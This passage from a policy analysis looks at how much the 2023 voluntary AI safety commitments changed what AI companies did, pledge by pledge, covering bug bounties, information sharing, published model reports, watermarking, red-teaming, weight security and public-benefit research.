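The episode also shows that the commitments still had some influence on the company. In November 2024, Anthropic declined to tell FedScoop whether it would stick to them under Trump. Four months later, a few social media posts by a watchdog group prompted a founder to say publicly that it would. Critics can hold a company to a public promise, and a company that cares about its reputation for safety will be embarrassed to be caught deleting one. The same pressure would work less well on a company without such a reputation.

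### Where an effect is most and least likely

The evidence that the commitments changed what companies did is strongest for the fourth pledge, on outside reporting. Bounties for AI flaws multiplied soon after the signing, Google linked its programme to the commitments, and OpenAI's rules before July 2023 show that paying for reports of model flaws was not yet the norm. Even so, the pledge probably only brought forward or widened programmes at a few large developers, since half the signatories still had no qualifying bounty at the end of 2024.

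Competitors don't normally tell each other about weaknesses in their products, and Bommasani told MIT Technology Review that the Frontier Model Forum could let them share safety information they would otherwise keep to themselves. But he doubted that working with a nonprofit the companies had funded was in the spirit of the pledge on information sharing. The White House talks may have helped create the Forum, but its members didn't sign an information-sharing agreement until March 2025, and government access to models depended on an institute that the commitments didn't create.

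The pledge to publish reports probably mattered most after a company had failed to publish one. OpenAI had already written a system card for GPT-4 before it made the pledge. But when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a report, critics could cite its written promise. Google then published a report, though it may have already planned to. OpenAI did not write one for GPT-4.1 despite similar criticism.

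The commitments may have sped up watermarking a little, but the evidence can't show by how much. DeepLearning.AI had singled out watermarking as the one promise that would be hard to keep, which should have made it a strong case for the commitments having an effect. Companies did mark more of their output in the following years. But C2PA was already two years old when they signed, companies outside the commitments also marked their images, and several governments were preparing to require it.

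The case that the commitments changed what companies did is weaker for red-teaming. The leading developers were already doing it before they signed, and most of the others still hadn't documented it by the end of 2024. There is hardly any evidence either way on the security of model weights, because companies disclosed so little, before or after signing, that even a large improvement could have gone unnoticed.

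The case that the commitments changed what companies did is weakest for the two pledges on societal research and public benefit. Their wording is so broad that almost any large technology company was already keeping part of them, and Salesforce and Meta earned some of their points for work done before they signed.
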